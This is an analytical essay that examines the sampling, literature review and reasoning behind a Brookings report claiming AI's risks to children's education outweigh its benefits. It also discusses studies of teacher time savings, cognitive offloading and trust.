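Brookings also ran a survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India. According to fitzyhistory, only 3% of them, or about nine teachers, did not use AI. The report then describes what the others did with it:

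- 27% were "beginning to explore" AI
- 37% were "trying a few things"
- 34% were "regularly integrating" it into their work
- 24% had created specific AI activities
- 17% had trained or supported colleagues

These add up to 139%, so many teachers must have chosen more than one description, which makes the result harder to interpret than it seems from the 3% alone. Between 34% and 75% of teachers did at least one of the last three things, all of which go beyond trying AI out. The share would be 34% if the same people chose all three, and 75% if nobody chose more than one of them. A teacher who had opened ChatGPT twice would count as a user, just like one who trained the rest of the school.

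The report also states that in 78% of "teacher responses", teachers said they used AI mainly for productivity, such as emails to parents, marking and worksheets. fitzyhistory was surprised by how few teachers did not use AI, and rightly warned against generalising from a small sample in two countries. It's hard to tell how surprising the result is without knowing how Brookings reached the teachers. An online survey about AI, for instance, would tend to attract teachers who already use it. A combined figure for the United States and India could also hide a large difference between them.

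The 303 surveyed teachers are almost certainly not part of the 505. Brookings describes the 505 as people who took part in interviews, focus groups and consultations, and does not mention a survey. The interviews included 117 teachers, so for the 505 to include all 303, at least 186 of the 232 people consulted would also have to be teachers from these two countries. That is unlikely, because Brookings describes the consultations as meetings with education leaders and technologists. A few teachers might have both answered the survey and given an interview. The 71 people in focus groups and the 232 in consultations also add up to 303, but this is probably a coincidence.

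Press coverage does not always distinguish between these sources. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says*, refers to "teachers surveyed for the report", "survey responses" and "surveyed experts". Readers could easily take this to mean that Brookings sent everyone the same questionnaire.

Figures from other organisations add to the confusion. *About AI and Kids* reports that 42% of students turn to AI for friendship and 19% for romance, and notes that these figures come from American survey data cited in the report. Michigan Public traces the 42% to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and explains that these students said they *or someone they know* had used AI for companionship. Neither figure describes Brookings' participants or the share of students who do these things themselves.

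### Why the percentages do not describe students in general

Suppose, generously, that the 68 students were a random sample of the world's students and that the 65% counted people. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the 65% of 68 students, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/68), or about 11 percentage points, so the true share would plausibly lie between 54% and 76%. For the 46% of 41 parents, the margin is about 15 points, which gives a range from 31% to 61%. The 19-point gap between students and parents would have a margin of about 19 points, so the true gap could be close to zero. The two-point gap between parents and teachers would be too small to distinguish from chance. Only the gaps between students and teachers, and between the experts and the other groups, would clearly be larger than chance could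 explain.

The sample does not support even these margins. The formula measures only chance error, and it works because random selection gives every member of the population a known chance of being chosen. Nobody knows what chance a given student had of ending up in this study. If the researchers met students mainly through schools that were already anxious about AI, the 65% would be too high, and interviewing 680 such students instead of 68 would not help. The margin would fall to less than four points, but the estimate would be just as wrong. Counting answers makes the margins even less reliable, because several answers from one student are not independent.

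The figures therefore describe only what came up in these conversations, and are not even small-sample estimates for a wider population. They still show that students raised the concern about thinking clearly more than any other group, including the experts. This is a good reason to use a random sample to test whether the same is true of students in general.

### What the participants' own words add

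A purposive sample is much better at showing the range of people's experiences and the reasons behind their opinions. One honest interviewee may be enough to show that something happens. If a student describes using a chatbot on a phone to get around a school's ban, schools learn that this is possible, though not how common it is. The breadth of perspectives that Penuel praised in his review is useful here, because recruiting people from many countries and occupations makes the researchers more likely to hear about something they hadn't thought of.

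One student explained the appeal of AI by saying, "With AI, we can catch up just like learners in other countries." A coder would record this as one mention of better access to education. But the remark also suggests why two students might use the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions about it. This student was comparing AI with having little exposure to knowledge, while a student with good teachers and a full library might be comparing it with doing the work unaided. Whether AI is a benefit depends heavily on the alternative, which a count of benefits doesn't record.

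One parent feared that a son "might trust an AI platform more than me", especially with personal doubts. The slides list this under social and emotional development, next to loneliness and emotional manipulation. The parent fears no longer being the person he turns to, and doesn't say that he is lonely or that the chatbot manipulates him. This could happen even if the chatbot's advice were excellent, so better safeguards in the software would do little to prevent it.

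Quotations have their own weakness because the researchers choose them, and they are more likely to put a vivid remark on a slide than a dull one. Readers can't see how many people said the opposite. Brookings also labels speakers only as "student", "parent" or "teacher", with no country or age, so readers can't check whether the student who wanted to catch up lives somewhere with few books or simply feels behind.

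Some of what the researchers heard would be hard to count fairly under any scheme. In the Brookings podcast, Winthrop says parents in the study were struggling with how to protect their children from the dangers of AI while also preparing them for the world they will enter. A parent who feels this way might name one harm and one benefit, and the coders would count one answer on each side. That parent would look balanced or even indifferent, despite worrying both about AI's dangers and about introducing it to their child too late.

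## The review of more than 400 studies

The interviews and the Delphi panel recorded what people had experienced or expected. The researchers had to rely on other people's work for measured effects on larger numbers of students, so they reviewed more than 400 publications.

### What Brookings has published about the review

Brookings describes these publications as "over 400 articles and studies" in its slides, "over 400 studies" on the report's web page, and "more than 400 research articles" in its commentary on the findings. A research article is normally a paper in an academic journal, but an "article" can also be a newspaper story or a blog post.

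The slides' wording is probably the most accurate, because the sources Brookings names vary in type. The ten endnotes in its summary include a news story about ChatGPT's user numbers, a 1994 encyclopedia entry on child development, two working papers, a UNESCO book on technology during the pandemic, an essay in *The Conversation* and a newsletter. All ten support the introduction or the three premises. The summary's account of benefits and risks has no endnotes, so readers can't trace its findings to particular studies.

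The full report cites works by author and year, so readers can check individual claims. For example, *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly*, a blog post by a high school English teacher, quotes a passage from the report that cites a 1994 work by Tyack and Tobin for the claim that schools have barely changed since the late nineteenth century. This citation suggests that some of the 400 publications are about schooling in general, not AI. Readers still can't check what the researchers read and left out.

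The material also includes surveys by other organisations. The slides' table of children's AI use in seven countries draws on surveys by the market research firm Ipsos, a mobile phone company and a child welfare foundation, among others, which asked different questions. In Australia, 94% of respondents aged 14 to 17 had used a generative AI tool "in any capacity", which would include a student who had tried one once. The figure for Taiwan, 58%, covers only students who use AI at least once a week. Because of these differences, the table shows that use is common in all seven countries but can't show where it is most common.

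Brookings states on its task force page that the review ran from January to October 2025, the same months as the interviews, but doesn't give the date of the last search. That date matters because the research is growing quickly. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) describes a research database that a Stanford University team keeps for school leaders. The number of papers in it doubled between January and September 2025, so a search in January would have missed about half of the papers there by September.

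The summary, slides and web pages don't list the databases or search terms that the researchers used. They also don't give the rules for including a publication, the number of publications rejected or any grading of quality.

### What a systematic review adds

Brookings calls its work a "close review", a fair term for careful reading without a fixed procedure. It does not claim to have done a systematic review, which is a literature review with a published search, stated rules for including studies, and a grade for each study's quality. Each of those steps guards against a particular mistake, and several of those mistakes would be easy to make in a project like this one.

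Reviewers usually write down their question and search terms before they start searching. They have to consider everything the search returns, including studies with dull or unwelcome results. Without a fixed search, people tend to read studies they already know, studies colleagues send them and studies that have been in the news. A study in which ChatGPT weakened students' thinking is more likely to reach the news than one that found no difference. The Brookings researchers were also talking to people about what could go wrong during these months, some of whom may have recommended reading.

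Reviewers next set rules for which studies to include. They might accept only studies of people under 18, or only studies that tested what students had learned. Two people often apply the rules separately and then compare their decisions. This makes it harder to accept a weak study for its convenient conclusion while rejecting an equally weak one. The rules also define the review's scope. Fesler and colleagues, for example, excluded research on tutoring systems from before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

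Grading studies by strength prevents many weak ones from outweighing a few strong ones. If ten surveys find that teachers think a tool helps, and one good experiment finds no improvement in test scores, the experiment is better evidence about learning than all ten surveys, which only measure teachers' opinions. In the review for the National Education Policy Center, Penuel objected that Brookings had not graded the studies.

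Fesler and colleagues show how much difference grading the evidence can make. They began with the 818 papers in their database in October 2025, the month Brookings finished its own review. A language model first sorted the papers by whether they gave strong evidence of cause and effect, using the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, an American government service that rates education research. At least two people then checked each study used in the findings. Only 20 papers remained, about 2.4%. Fourteen covered students' use of AI, and seven of them took place in universities. None took place in an American school.

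At the same rate, about ten of Brookings' 400 publications would be this strong. The true number could be higher, because researchers who choose their reading by hand may choose better studies, or lower, because some of the 400 aren't about AI. The total of more than 400 measures how widely the researchers read, but gives little idea of how much they could learn about AI's effects on children.

A strict filter also has drawbacks. Most of the papers in the Stanford database are preprints, posted before peer review, and the search missed papers that don't use the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence". More importantly, limiting a review to strong experiments leaves almost no evidence on subjects that nobody has tested that way. Fesler and colleagues found very little causal evidence about AI's effects on children's social and emotional development. But teenagers were already using AI companions,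 so Brookings could hardly ignore them for lack of such evidence.

A scoping review might have been a better model for a premortem than a systematic review. Researchers use scoping reviews to map the literature on a broad subject, usually without grading its quality. They still publish their search methods and inclusion rules, which Brookings could have done without leaving out any of its material.

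### The evidence that AI saves teachers time

A British trial of lesson planning has the strongest design of the studies that readers have identified in the report. It appears on page 39, according to fitzyhistory, next to a Gallup survey on the same subject.

Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, studied 259 science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds in 68 schools. They randomly assigned each school to one of two groups. Teachers in one group used ChatGPT to prepare lessons and had an online guide to using it well. Those in the other agreed to plan these lessons without generative AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so ChatGPT and the guide are the most likely explanation for any sizeable difference between them.

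The trial lasted ten weeks in the summer term of 2024. In the last five weeks, a typical teacher in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other group, a difference of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. A panel of experts compared samples of the lesson materials without knowing how the teachers had made them, and found no evidence that the quality differed.

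The 31% reduction is the average difference in one trial, but ProFuturo describes it as reductions "of up to 31 percent" in "controlled trials", as if it were the largest of several results. According to Fesler and colleagues, the reduction was already 27% in the first five weeks. It then grew slightly, even though teachers used ChatGPT for a smaller share of their lessons, perhaps because they had learned where it helped. Most used it for one or two activities, such as writing quiz questions.

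The trial is good evidence that ChatGPT can save teachers time, but not that students benefit. The Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that co-funded the trial, gives the time saving a "high security rating" on its page *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* and leaves the entry for students' progress blank. Brookings' slides list "Saved time reinvested to directly benefit students" as part of the benefit. Roy and colleagues found that teachers typically spent the time on other planning and teaching tasks or worked less. Some of that might help students, and a less tired teacher may stay in the job longer, but the researchers didn't test either possibility.

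The Gallup figure is much larger. According to Michigan Public, it shows that American teachers who use AI save an average of nearly six hours a week, or about six weeks over a school year. The six weeks are the weekly saving added up over the year, since nearly six hours a week for 37 weeks is about 220 hours, or five and a half 40-hour weeks.

Six hours is about 14 times the saving in the British trial. Part of the gap is due to scope, because the trial covered planning for one subject in two year groups, while the survey covered teachers' use of AI more generally, which can include marking, worksheets and emails to parents. But the survey also had no comparison group. Teachers had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, which is hard to do accurately, and people who have chosen to use a tool may be inclined to think well of it. Six hours may be about right for some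 enthusiastic users. The trial's 25 minutes is a far more reliable estimate of what an average teacher would save, though it applies to a smaller part of the job.

Both studies are about adults at work. On page 57 of the Brookings report, as quoted by fitzyhistory, the authors write that professionals use AI to speed up work that they "often already know how to do", while students "are not mini-professionals". A science teacher who asks for ten quiz questions can see which ones are wrong, but a 12-year-old who asks for the answers often can't see which answers are wrong. By the authors' reasoning, then, the best evidence of benefit shows little about what happens when children use the same tool.

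The published accounts of benefits to children's learning mostly describe what teachers reported. Michigan Public quotes the report's statement that teachers find AI can "spark creativity" and help students past writer's block. Teachers can see when a student starts writing sooner, but it is harder for them to judge whether the student would have learned more by struggling alone.

### The 3G study as an analogy

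The largest study in the summary is Jain and Stemper's working paper on 3G mobile internet. Students' test scores and social ties worsened as 3G spread, and Brookings uses the paper to support its premise that technology alone does not improve education.

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to receive 3G, so economists who study this kind of change usually compare places that got the network earlier with similar places that got it later. If scores fall in the places that have just received 3G but not in those still without it, the network is a plausible cause. The comparison works only if nothing else that affects scores changed along with 3G coverage, so researchers have to check for other explanations. For example, a region that gets better coverage may also be getting richer or changing its schools.

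This is stronger in two respects than most of what the authors could find on AI. It measured children's performance on tests, and it covered almost two decades. But Brookings' summary doesn't give the size of the effect. With 2.5 million students, a drop can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, and still be too small for a teacher to notice.

The data also end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. The analogy with AI is reasonable for Brookings' premise, and it may also apply to how students spend their time. A teenager who talks to a chatbot all evening isn't reading or seeing friends, just as one who spent the evening on social media in 2015 wasn't.

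The 3G result is much less informative about cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. A 3G phone could distract a student from an essay, but it couldn't write the essay or explain a difficult paragraph three times in different words. The result could therefore make generative AI look either less harmful or less useful than it is.

### The evidence on cognitive offloading

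The report's most serious charge against AI is that it weakens children's thinking. The report explains this on page 56 as a loop, in a passage Winthrop quotes in Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026). Students hand some of their thinking to an AI tool and get good grades for less time and effort. This encourages them to hand over more, which increases their dependence and leads to "cognitive decline".

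Each step in the loop is plausible, but the account is a theory that many participants share. The report introduces the loop as "what study participants view as a straightforward progression", and Winthrop says the terms "cognitive offloading" and "cognitive decline" appear because participants described their experiences that way. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure the same students' unaided work several times and compare the results with those of similar students who used less AI.

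Winthrop now prefers the term "cognitive stunting" to "decline", because "decline" usually refers to the loss of abilities in old age, whereas children are still building theirs. The new term requires different evidence, since a stunted student could improve every year and still achieve less than they would have without AI. Researchers could detect a decline by comparing a student's performance with the year before, but they could detect stunting only by comparing the student with others. Winthrop notes that there is currently no systematic way to assess which AI products or habits put children's development at risk.

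In the same commentary, Winthrop mentions two studies without saying whether the report used them. In a large survey-type study, people who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores, especially younger people. This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, because students who find reasoning difficult have more reason to ask a chatbot. In the other study, researchers recorded brain activity while people wrote essays and found less of it among those using ChatGPT. This is apparently the study by Kosmyna and colleagues that Fesler and colleagues also summarise, which found weaker recall as well. The Brookings team probably knew it, because the report's term "cognitive debt" is also in the study's title. But lower brain activity during a task shows only that people made less effort at that moment, not that they had lost any ability.

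A high school experiment in Turkey by Bastani and colleagues comes much closer to testing the loop. According to Fesler and colleagues, the researchers compared students who prepared for a mathematics exam in three ways:

- Some practised with a general-purpose chatbot. They did better during practice than students without a chatbot, but substantially worse than those students in the exam, which they took without AI.
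- Some practised with a tutoring chatbot that gave hints without giving away the answer. They did about as well in the exam as students without a chatbot.
- The rest worked through the problems with a textbook.

The participants were of school age, the exam tested what they could do alone, and the experiment compared two kinds of software that Brookings expects to have opposite effects. The result for the general chatbot supports the worry about offloading. The result for the tutor only partly supports Brookings' hopes for well-designed tools, because the hints prevented the harm without improving exam scores. However, Brookings doesn't mention the experiment in its summary or slides, and none of the press accounts lists it among the report's sources. Counting it as part of the basis for the verdict would be a mistake unless the report itself cites it.

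### The evidence on writing

The report also links AI to less original writing. Roytburg (2026), in *Teachers decry AI as brain-rotting junk food for kids*, describes research in which each additional human essay added two to eight times as many unique ideas as each additional ChatGPT essay. Mutantfrog lists a figure on the same comparison among the report's highlights.

Suppose a teacher has read 50 essays on the same question. If the next student essay adds four new ideas and the next ChatGPT essay adds one, the ratio is four to one. The measure reflects how varied a set of essays is. A single ChatGPT essay might contain more ideas than a single student's essay, but the next ChatGPT essay would contain mostly the same ones.

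This is a real concern for a class in which everyone submits a chatbot's work. But the comparison was between texts, so it doesn't show whether students who use ChatGPT for a year have fewer ideas of their own afterwards, or how varied the essays would be if students wrote them and used AI only for comments.

The evidence quoted from the report for the claim that students' writing skills are declining is again teachers' opinions. Teachers worried that students might skip "essential processes such as forming logical arguments", and the authors write that dependence "may hinder" the development of skills over time. The word "may" fits this evidence, but the slides list the same risk as "Declining writing skills".

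### The evidence on companions, trust and access

On AI companions, Brookings relies mainly on surveys and expert advice. One slide cites Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media use, for the finding that one in three American teenagers likes talking to an AI friend at least as much as talking to a human. The finding is based on what teenagers say they prefer, and a single survey can't show whether loneliness leads them to prefer chatbots or using chatbots makes them lonelier.

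The commentary on the findings also cites a June 2025 health advisory in which the American Psychological Association warns that manipulative design in companion software "may displace or interfere with the development of healthy real-world relationships". An advisory gives the judgment of people who know the research, not a new measurement, so counting it as one of the 400 "studies" would be misleading. It can still be sensible to act on an advisory before the studies exist.

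Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI’s risks in education* reports that nearly one in five teachers interviewed for the study worried about AI's effect on students' well-being, while only 7% of students mentioned emotional harm from chatbots. The researchers considered two possible explanations, that most children are not emotionally dependent on chatbots or that they can't recognise that they are. Both are plausible, but if students may not recognise emotional harm, their frequent remarks about harm to thinking may also be unreliable.

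Beckermann (2026), in *The Great Unwiring*, a podcast for teachers, discusses several other surveys that the report cites. In one, more than half of American public secondary teachers felt that AI had made them more distrustful of students' work. In Brookings' own interviews, 16% of teachers called the loss of trust a significant concern, according to Piedmont Exedra. These figures are compatible because many teachers who tell a survey that they have become more suspicious would not, unprompted, name this as one of AI's main dangers.

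Some of the surveys are only loosely connected to generative AI. The report cites a Center for Internet Security finding that 82% of 5,000 American schools experienced a cyberattack between July 2023 and December 2024. Schools that store more student data for AI tools have more to lose in an attack. But hackers were attacking schools long before ChatGPT, and the 82% figure doesn't show how many of the attacks involved AI.

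In poorer rural counties in the United States, 15% of students may use AI at school, compared with 41% in wealthier urban communities. Brookings treats this as a widening of inequality, which is correct if AI at school helps students. But if the risks currently overshadow the benefits, the rural students might be better off without it. Brookings could reply that supervised use at school is safer, and that students without it still use chatbots at home with less guidance. This is reasonable, but it depends on a difference between supervised and unsupervised use that the survey did not measure.

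### Whether benefits and risks have the same kind of evidence

The table compares the evidence above that either Brookings or readers of the report connect to the study. It leaves out Bastani's experiment and the two studies in Winthrop's later commentary.

| Evidence | Used for | People or material | What researchers measured or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Benefit | Science teachers | Planning time and quality of materials, in a ten-week randomised trial |
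| Gallup | Benefit | American teachers | Teachers' estimates of hours saved |
| Jain and Stemper | Doubt about technology in general | 15-year-olds | Test scores and social ties, before generative AI |
| Essay comparison | Risk | Essays by people and by ChatGPT | Number of new ideas |
| Account of the offloading loop | Risk | The study's participants | Views and experiences |
| Common Sense Media | Risk | American teenagers | Feelings about AI friends |

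The evidence of benefit includes a randomised trial of generative AI, and the evidence of risk in the table does not. But the trial measured teachers' time, and a saving of 25 minutes says little about whether children are better educated. The evidence of risk concerns much more important outcomes, and more of it comes from young people, but it consists mainly of opinions and indirect comparisons. A reader could therefore trust the benefits more because of the study designs, or pay more attention to the risks because they are more relevant to children. Presenting the two kinds of evidence in matching lists of six, without grading them, can make them look equally strong.

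Effects also differ in how soon they appear, which is just as important. Researchers can measure saved planning time within weeks. If AI slowly weakens children's ability to reason, the damage might take years to show in a test, and a ten-week trial could miss it. The lack of strong experiments showing long-term harm is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. Short trials could also miss long-term benefits, such as a patient AI tutor keeping a struggling student interested in mathematics until the end of school.

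### What the authors admit about the evidence

The authors acknowledge in the summary that rigorous studies following students over time are still scarce, for both learning and well-being. They also write, as quoted by Piedmont Exedra, that nobody, including the people who make AI, can predict its "potential dangers or benefits with complete accuracy".

The scarcity was hard to avoid. ChatGPT was less than three years old when the review ended in October 2025, so a child who was seven at its release was only nine or ten. Even researchers who began a study on the day it was released would have had little time to publish, and the chatbots children used in 2025 were very different from the first version. The report's 12 recommendations include more research on children's learning and development.

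The authors are sometimes less cautious elsewhere. The commentary on the findings describes offloading and dependency as "atrophying students' learning", and the task force page refers to "the damages it has already caused". Some harms can be established without long studies. A single documented case is enough to show that a chatbot has given a child dangerous advice, and a teacher can know that a student didn't write an essay. But atrophy is a change in ability over time, so measuring it would take the long-term studies that the authors say are scarce. The interviews and surveys can show that many people believe it is happening.

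## How the authors concluded that risks outweigh benefits

Brookings sorted what it learned from participants and publications into six benefits and six risks. In its slides, Brookings lists these benefits:

- access, such as individual attention in crowded classrooms or lessons for children in remote areas
- time savings for teachers on planning, marking and paperwork
- better learning outcomes, for example in reading for second-language learners
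- personalisation, through programs that adjust to each student
- accessibility for neurodivergent students and students with disabilities
- assessment that shows more precisely where a student is struggling

The six risks are the same as the categories for participants' answers: harm to cognitive development, harm to social and emotional development, loss of trust, threats to safety, dependence and inequality.

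The study's lists of risks and benefits are equally long, so counting entries doesn't show which outweighs the other. The FOX 13 News headline *New report on student AI use finds more risks than benefits* would be wrong if read as a count.

Adding up the effects would be hard too, partly because fairness is listed as both a benefit and a risk. According to Piedmont Exedra, AI could bring lessons to an estimated 250 million young people who can't reliably get them, but the free tools are the least accurate. In the podcast by Winthrop and colleagues, Winthrop said that an average free chatbot was about 70% accurate on a test of 57 subjects, compared with 85% for expensive versions. These look like the scores of older models, and newer chatbots do better. To calculate a total, someone would have to measure a lesson that a child would otherwise never have had on the same scale as a wrong answer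 given to a child who has a teacher.

In its summary and slides, Brookings doesn't weight the risks and benefits or measure them in a common unit. It argues instead that the risks are of a different kind from the benefits.

### The argument from kind

On the report's web page, Brookings writes that the risks overshadow the benefits "largely because the risks of AI differ in nature from its benefits". The argument has three steps:

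1. Overusing AI harms children's foundational development, which is the growth of the cognitive, social and emotional capacities that a child needs in order to learn at all.
2. AI's benefits depend on those capacities, and on trust between teachers and students.
3. The risks can therefore stop the benefits from being realised.

fitzyhistory calls the benefits additive and the risks foundational. A good library, for example, adds to what a student can learn, but only if the student can read. If a chatbot kept a child from learning to read well, the child would lose most of the use of the library too. The authors can therefore accept that all six benefits are real and still reach a negative verdict.

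### The support for each step

Most of the evidence that overuse harms development comes from the participants. The literature review adds theory and some indirect studies. The authors write on page 58, as quoted by fitzyhistory, that students "naturally take shortcuts when given the opportunity". Students who do this miss the practice, and Brookings warns in its commentary on the findings that they may also come to expect learning to be easy and give up sooner when it isn't.

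In a Center for Humane Technology podcast interview, *AI Is Breaking Education. Rebecca Winthrop Has the Blueprint to Fix It*, Winthrop answered the common objection that people once worried about calculators in the same way. She said that a calculator took over one small part of mathematics, and teachers still taught children arithmetic first, whereas a chatbot can also write the English essay, produce the computer code and talk like a person. This is a good reason not to assume that chatbots are harmless because calculators were, though it doesn't show how much harm they do. The authors are also a little selective with history, since they treat social media as a warning but reject the calculator as reassurance, even though chatbots differ from both.

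The authors support the claim that the benefits depend on children's development with examples and with research into how children learn, which is also the basis for the first of their three premises. In the podcast by Winthrop and colleagues, Swisher recalled a chatbot insisting that Mars was the largest planet. Swisher knew it was Jupiter, but a student who didn't would have had little reason to object. Winthrop similarly argues that AI companions tend to agree with whatever a child says, and that a child used to constant agreement may find it hard to accept correction. Teachers and good tutoring programs depend on students accepting correction.

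The claim about trust draws on interviews and surveys. Winthrop told the Center for Humane Technology that half of teachers don't trust that students' work is their own, and that half of students suspect their teachers of secretly using AI to plan lessons or mark work. If a teacher doesn't know who wrote an essay, the teacher can't tell what the student has misunderstood. Some students saw AI feedback on their drafts as a lack of care, although their teachers wouldn't have had time to comment on the drafts themselves. Winthrop found the loss of trust the most worrying risk. Brookings also uses it in its official summary as the example of a risk that blocks a benefit, because good AI teaching materials lose much of their value without trust.

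The conclusion that risks can block benefits follows from the other two claims, but none of the study's published evidence tests it directly. Researchers could test it by giving the same tutoring program to students who rely heavily on chatbots and to similar students who don't, then comparing how much each group learns. If the heavy users learned just as much, over-reliance would not be blocking that benefit, even if it did harm in other ways.

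The argument also applies to some benefits better than others. An AI assessment of an essay is worthless if AI wrote the essay, and personalised exercises do little for a student who asks a chatbot for the answers. But a teacher saves planning time whether or not students over-rely on AI. In *The Risks and Rewards of AI in School* (Vilcarino, 2026), Winthrop describes children with aphasia, a disorder that impairs communication, who can now speak in class with a synthetic copy of their own voice. They benefit even if students use AI to write essays. The risk that AI will erode students' trust in their teachers also doesn't apply to children who have no teacher.

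Some of the risks don't fit the argument either. A data breach can do serious harm, but it doesn't make a child less able to learn. Safety risks and inequality therefore count mostly as harms to weigh against AI's benefits.

### A worked example

Brookings writes that the risks "may prevent the benefits from being realized", which is a much weaker claim than saying they "overshadow" the benefits. To support the stronger claim, the authors need to know roughly how many students over-rely on AI.

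In an invented example, using AI raises a student's test score by 5 points and over-reliance lowers it by 8. Every student uses AI, and a share *s* of them over-rely on it.

If the two effects add together, every student gains 5 points and the over-reliant students also lose 8. The average change is then 5 − 8*s* points, where *s* is the share of students who over-rely, so it is negative when *s* is above 5/8, or 62.5%.

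If over-reliance also cancels the benefit, the over-reliant students lose 8 points and gain nothing. The average change is then 5(1 − *s*) − 8*s* = 5 − 13*s*, where *s* is the share of students who over-rely. It becomes negative when more than 5/13 of students, or about 38.5%, over-rely.

| Share who over-rely | Average change if effects add up | Average change if over-reliance cancels the benefit |
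|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.0 | +1.75 |
| 50% | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| 75% | −1.0 | −4.75 |

At 50%, the same two effects lead to opposite verdicts, so the authors are right that the structure of the problem matters.

Lost trust could lower the threshold further, because it also affects students who use AI well. A teacher who suspects the whole class may give less useful feedback to everyone. Suppose the benefit to the other students shrinks in proportion to the share *s* who over-rely. The average change is then 5(1 − *s*)² − 8*s*, which turns negative when *s* passes about 30%.

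The choice between cancellation and simple addition matters most when the direct harm is small. If over-reliance lowered scores by 4 points instead of 8, simple addition would still leave over-reliant students a point ahead, so the average could never be negative. With cancellation, the average would be negative if more than about 56% of students were over-reliant. But if over-reliance only blocked the benefit and did no direct harm, the average could not fall below zero. The authors therefore need evidence of direct harm as well as the argument from kind.

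Brookings could not measure the share of students who rely too much on AI, because its participants were not a random sample. Surveys of AI use don't measure it either. Vilcarino cites a finding that 86% of American students used AI to some extent in the 2024–25 school year, but that includes students who barely used it. In PBS's *AI in the Classroom* (2026), the interviewer, Michel Martin, cited a survey by the research institute RAND in which 62% of students reported using AI for homework by the end of 2025. This is closer to a measure of over-reliance, but it counts students who asked for an explanation together with students who copied the answer.

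Winthrop's nearest substitute for a count of students who have come to over-rely on AI is "passenger mode". In a launch-event recording included in the podcast by Winthrop and colleagues, Winthrop said that most children are coasting through school and that generative AI is "a gift" to those who just want to get the work done. If most of the coasting children use it that way, the true share could easily be above 38.5%. But the research on passenger mode measured motivation, so it can't provide that count.

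### The instructional-core test

To sort uses of AI into good and bad, the authors ask how each one affects the instructional core, meaning teachers, students and content, and the interactions between them. The slides add parents. Mishra wrote that the report "focuses heavily" on this core and valued it for going beyond generic warnings. The authors call the two possible outcomes AI-enriched and AI-diminished learning, depending on whether AI strengthens or weakens the core. In the notes to its slides, Brookings gives examples for each part of the test:

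| What AI affects | Enriched learning | Diminished learning |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Dyslexic students can use the class materials | Students lose interest and disengage |
| Capabilities | Second-language learners understand more of what they read | AI does the work, and students' critical thinking declines |
| Interaction | New assessments help teachers respond to struggling students | Teachers and students lose trust in each other |

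The test has schools judge a tool by its effects on people, which is more useful than asking whether the tool is advanced or popular. But one use can pass part of the test and fail another. For example, AI feedback on a draft might improve a student's writing while convincing the student that the teacher doesn't care. The summary and slides have no rule for such cases.

The answer can also depend on when someone applies the test. With a chatbot, a student can write a better essay today but may be a weaker writer next year. Andreas Schleicher, who directs education and skills at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argued in Brookings' 29 June webinar *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2026) that AI has "divorced task performance from learning". Before AI, a student who could solve a quadratic equation had learned how to do it. Now a student might get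 the correct solution from a chatbot without learning the method. To apply the test to capabilities, schools therefore have to check what students can do without AI.

The test sorts uses of AI by their effects, so a school can apply it only if it knows or can guess those effects. It clarifies what the authors mean by "enriching" and "diminishing" but provides no evidence about which is more common. Brookings's official summary applies the test specifically to schooling, while the conclusion that risks outweigh benefits also covers children's conversations with AI companions at home.

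### Narrow and wide use

In the slides, Brookings gives a shorter rule, that benefits "appear to accrue" from "narrow" use of AI and risks from "wide" use. Winthrop credits the term "wide" to the Center for Humane Technology.

Narrow use has a specific purpose. In one of Winthrop's examples, a student reads a paragraph in an interactive textbook several times without understanding it and asks for a different explanation. Winthrop described wide use to Vilcarino as "unscaffolded, open-ended interactions with AI companions or chatbots". "Unscaffolded" means without built-in hints and limits that help a learner do the work.

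The rule is probably right about many cases, but it is partly circular. Winthrop also told Vilcarino that the benefits appear when schools combine narrow use with vetted content and good teaching. If good teaching is part of what makes a use narrow, we should expect narrow use to help. To test the rule, researchers would have to define narrow use by features they can see in advance, such as the tool's purpose or session length, and then measure what students learn.

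These features don't always go together. Winthrop told PBS that teachers' time savings come from narrow use, but the teachers in the British trial of lesson planning used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Their use was narrow because of the task and their own expertise rather than the software.

One of the report's success stories doesn't fit the rule either. fitzyhistory describes a passage on page 35 about girls and young women in Afghanistan, where the Taliban has banned them from education after primary school. An Afghan school uses AI to prepare lessons and sends them by WhatsApp, which is clearly narrow use. But for some isolated girls, chatbots have become "both tutors and emotional lifelines". In a country where girls had other options, such as open schools, the authors might well have treated an emotional bond with a chatbot as a risk.

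Winthrop relied heavily on this distinction when explaining the verdict in June. According to Brookings' transcript of the webinar, Winthrop accepted that narrow use has many potential benefits but said that this is "not how most kids are interfacing with gen AI". That seems likely, since children can easily open a chatbot on a phone. But even if nearly all students use general-purpose chatbots, only a fifth might over-rely on them, and the average student would then still gain in the first two versions of the invented example.

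### Observed and possible effects

Readers disagree about which side of the comparison is more speculative. fitzyhistory writes that AI's benefits in education remain "largely theoretical" while the harms are already here. One could almost as easily argue the reverse, since a randomised trial has measured the time that teachers save, while lasting damage to children's thinking is mostly a prediction. Both sides contain observed and possible effects:

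| | Already observed or reported | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Teachers save planning time; children with aphasia speak in class | Virtual-reality science lessons become affordable for ordinary schools |
| Harms | Teachers and students report less trust in each other | Children never develop the ability to think independently |

A fair comparison would weigh observed benefits against observed harms, or possible benefits against possible harms. The authors don't always separate the observed from the possible. Brookings' task force page refers in one sentence to AI's "potential negative risks and the damages it has already caused". In the June webinar, according to Brookings' transcript, Winthrop said that "the current and potential future risks, are outweighing currently the benefits". Taken literally, this compares both current and possible future harms with only current benefits.

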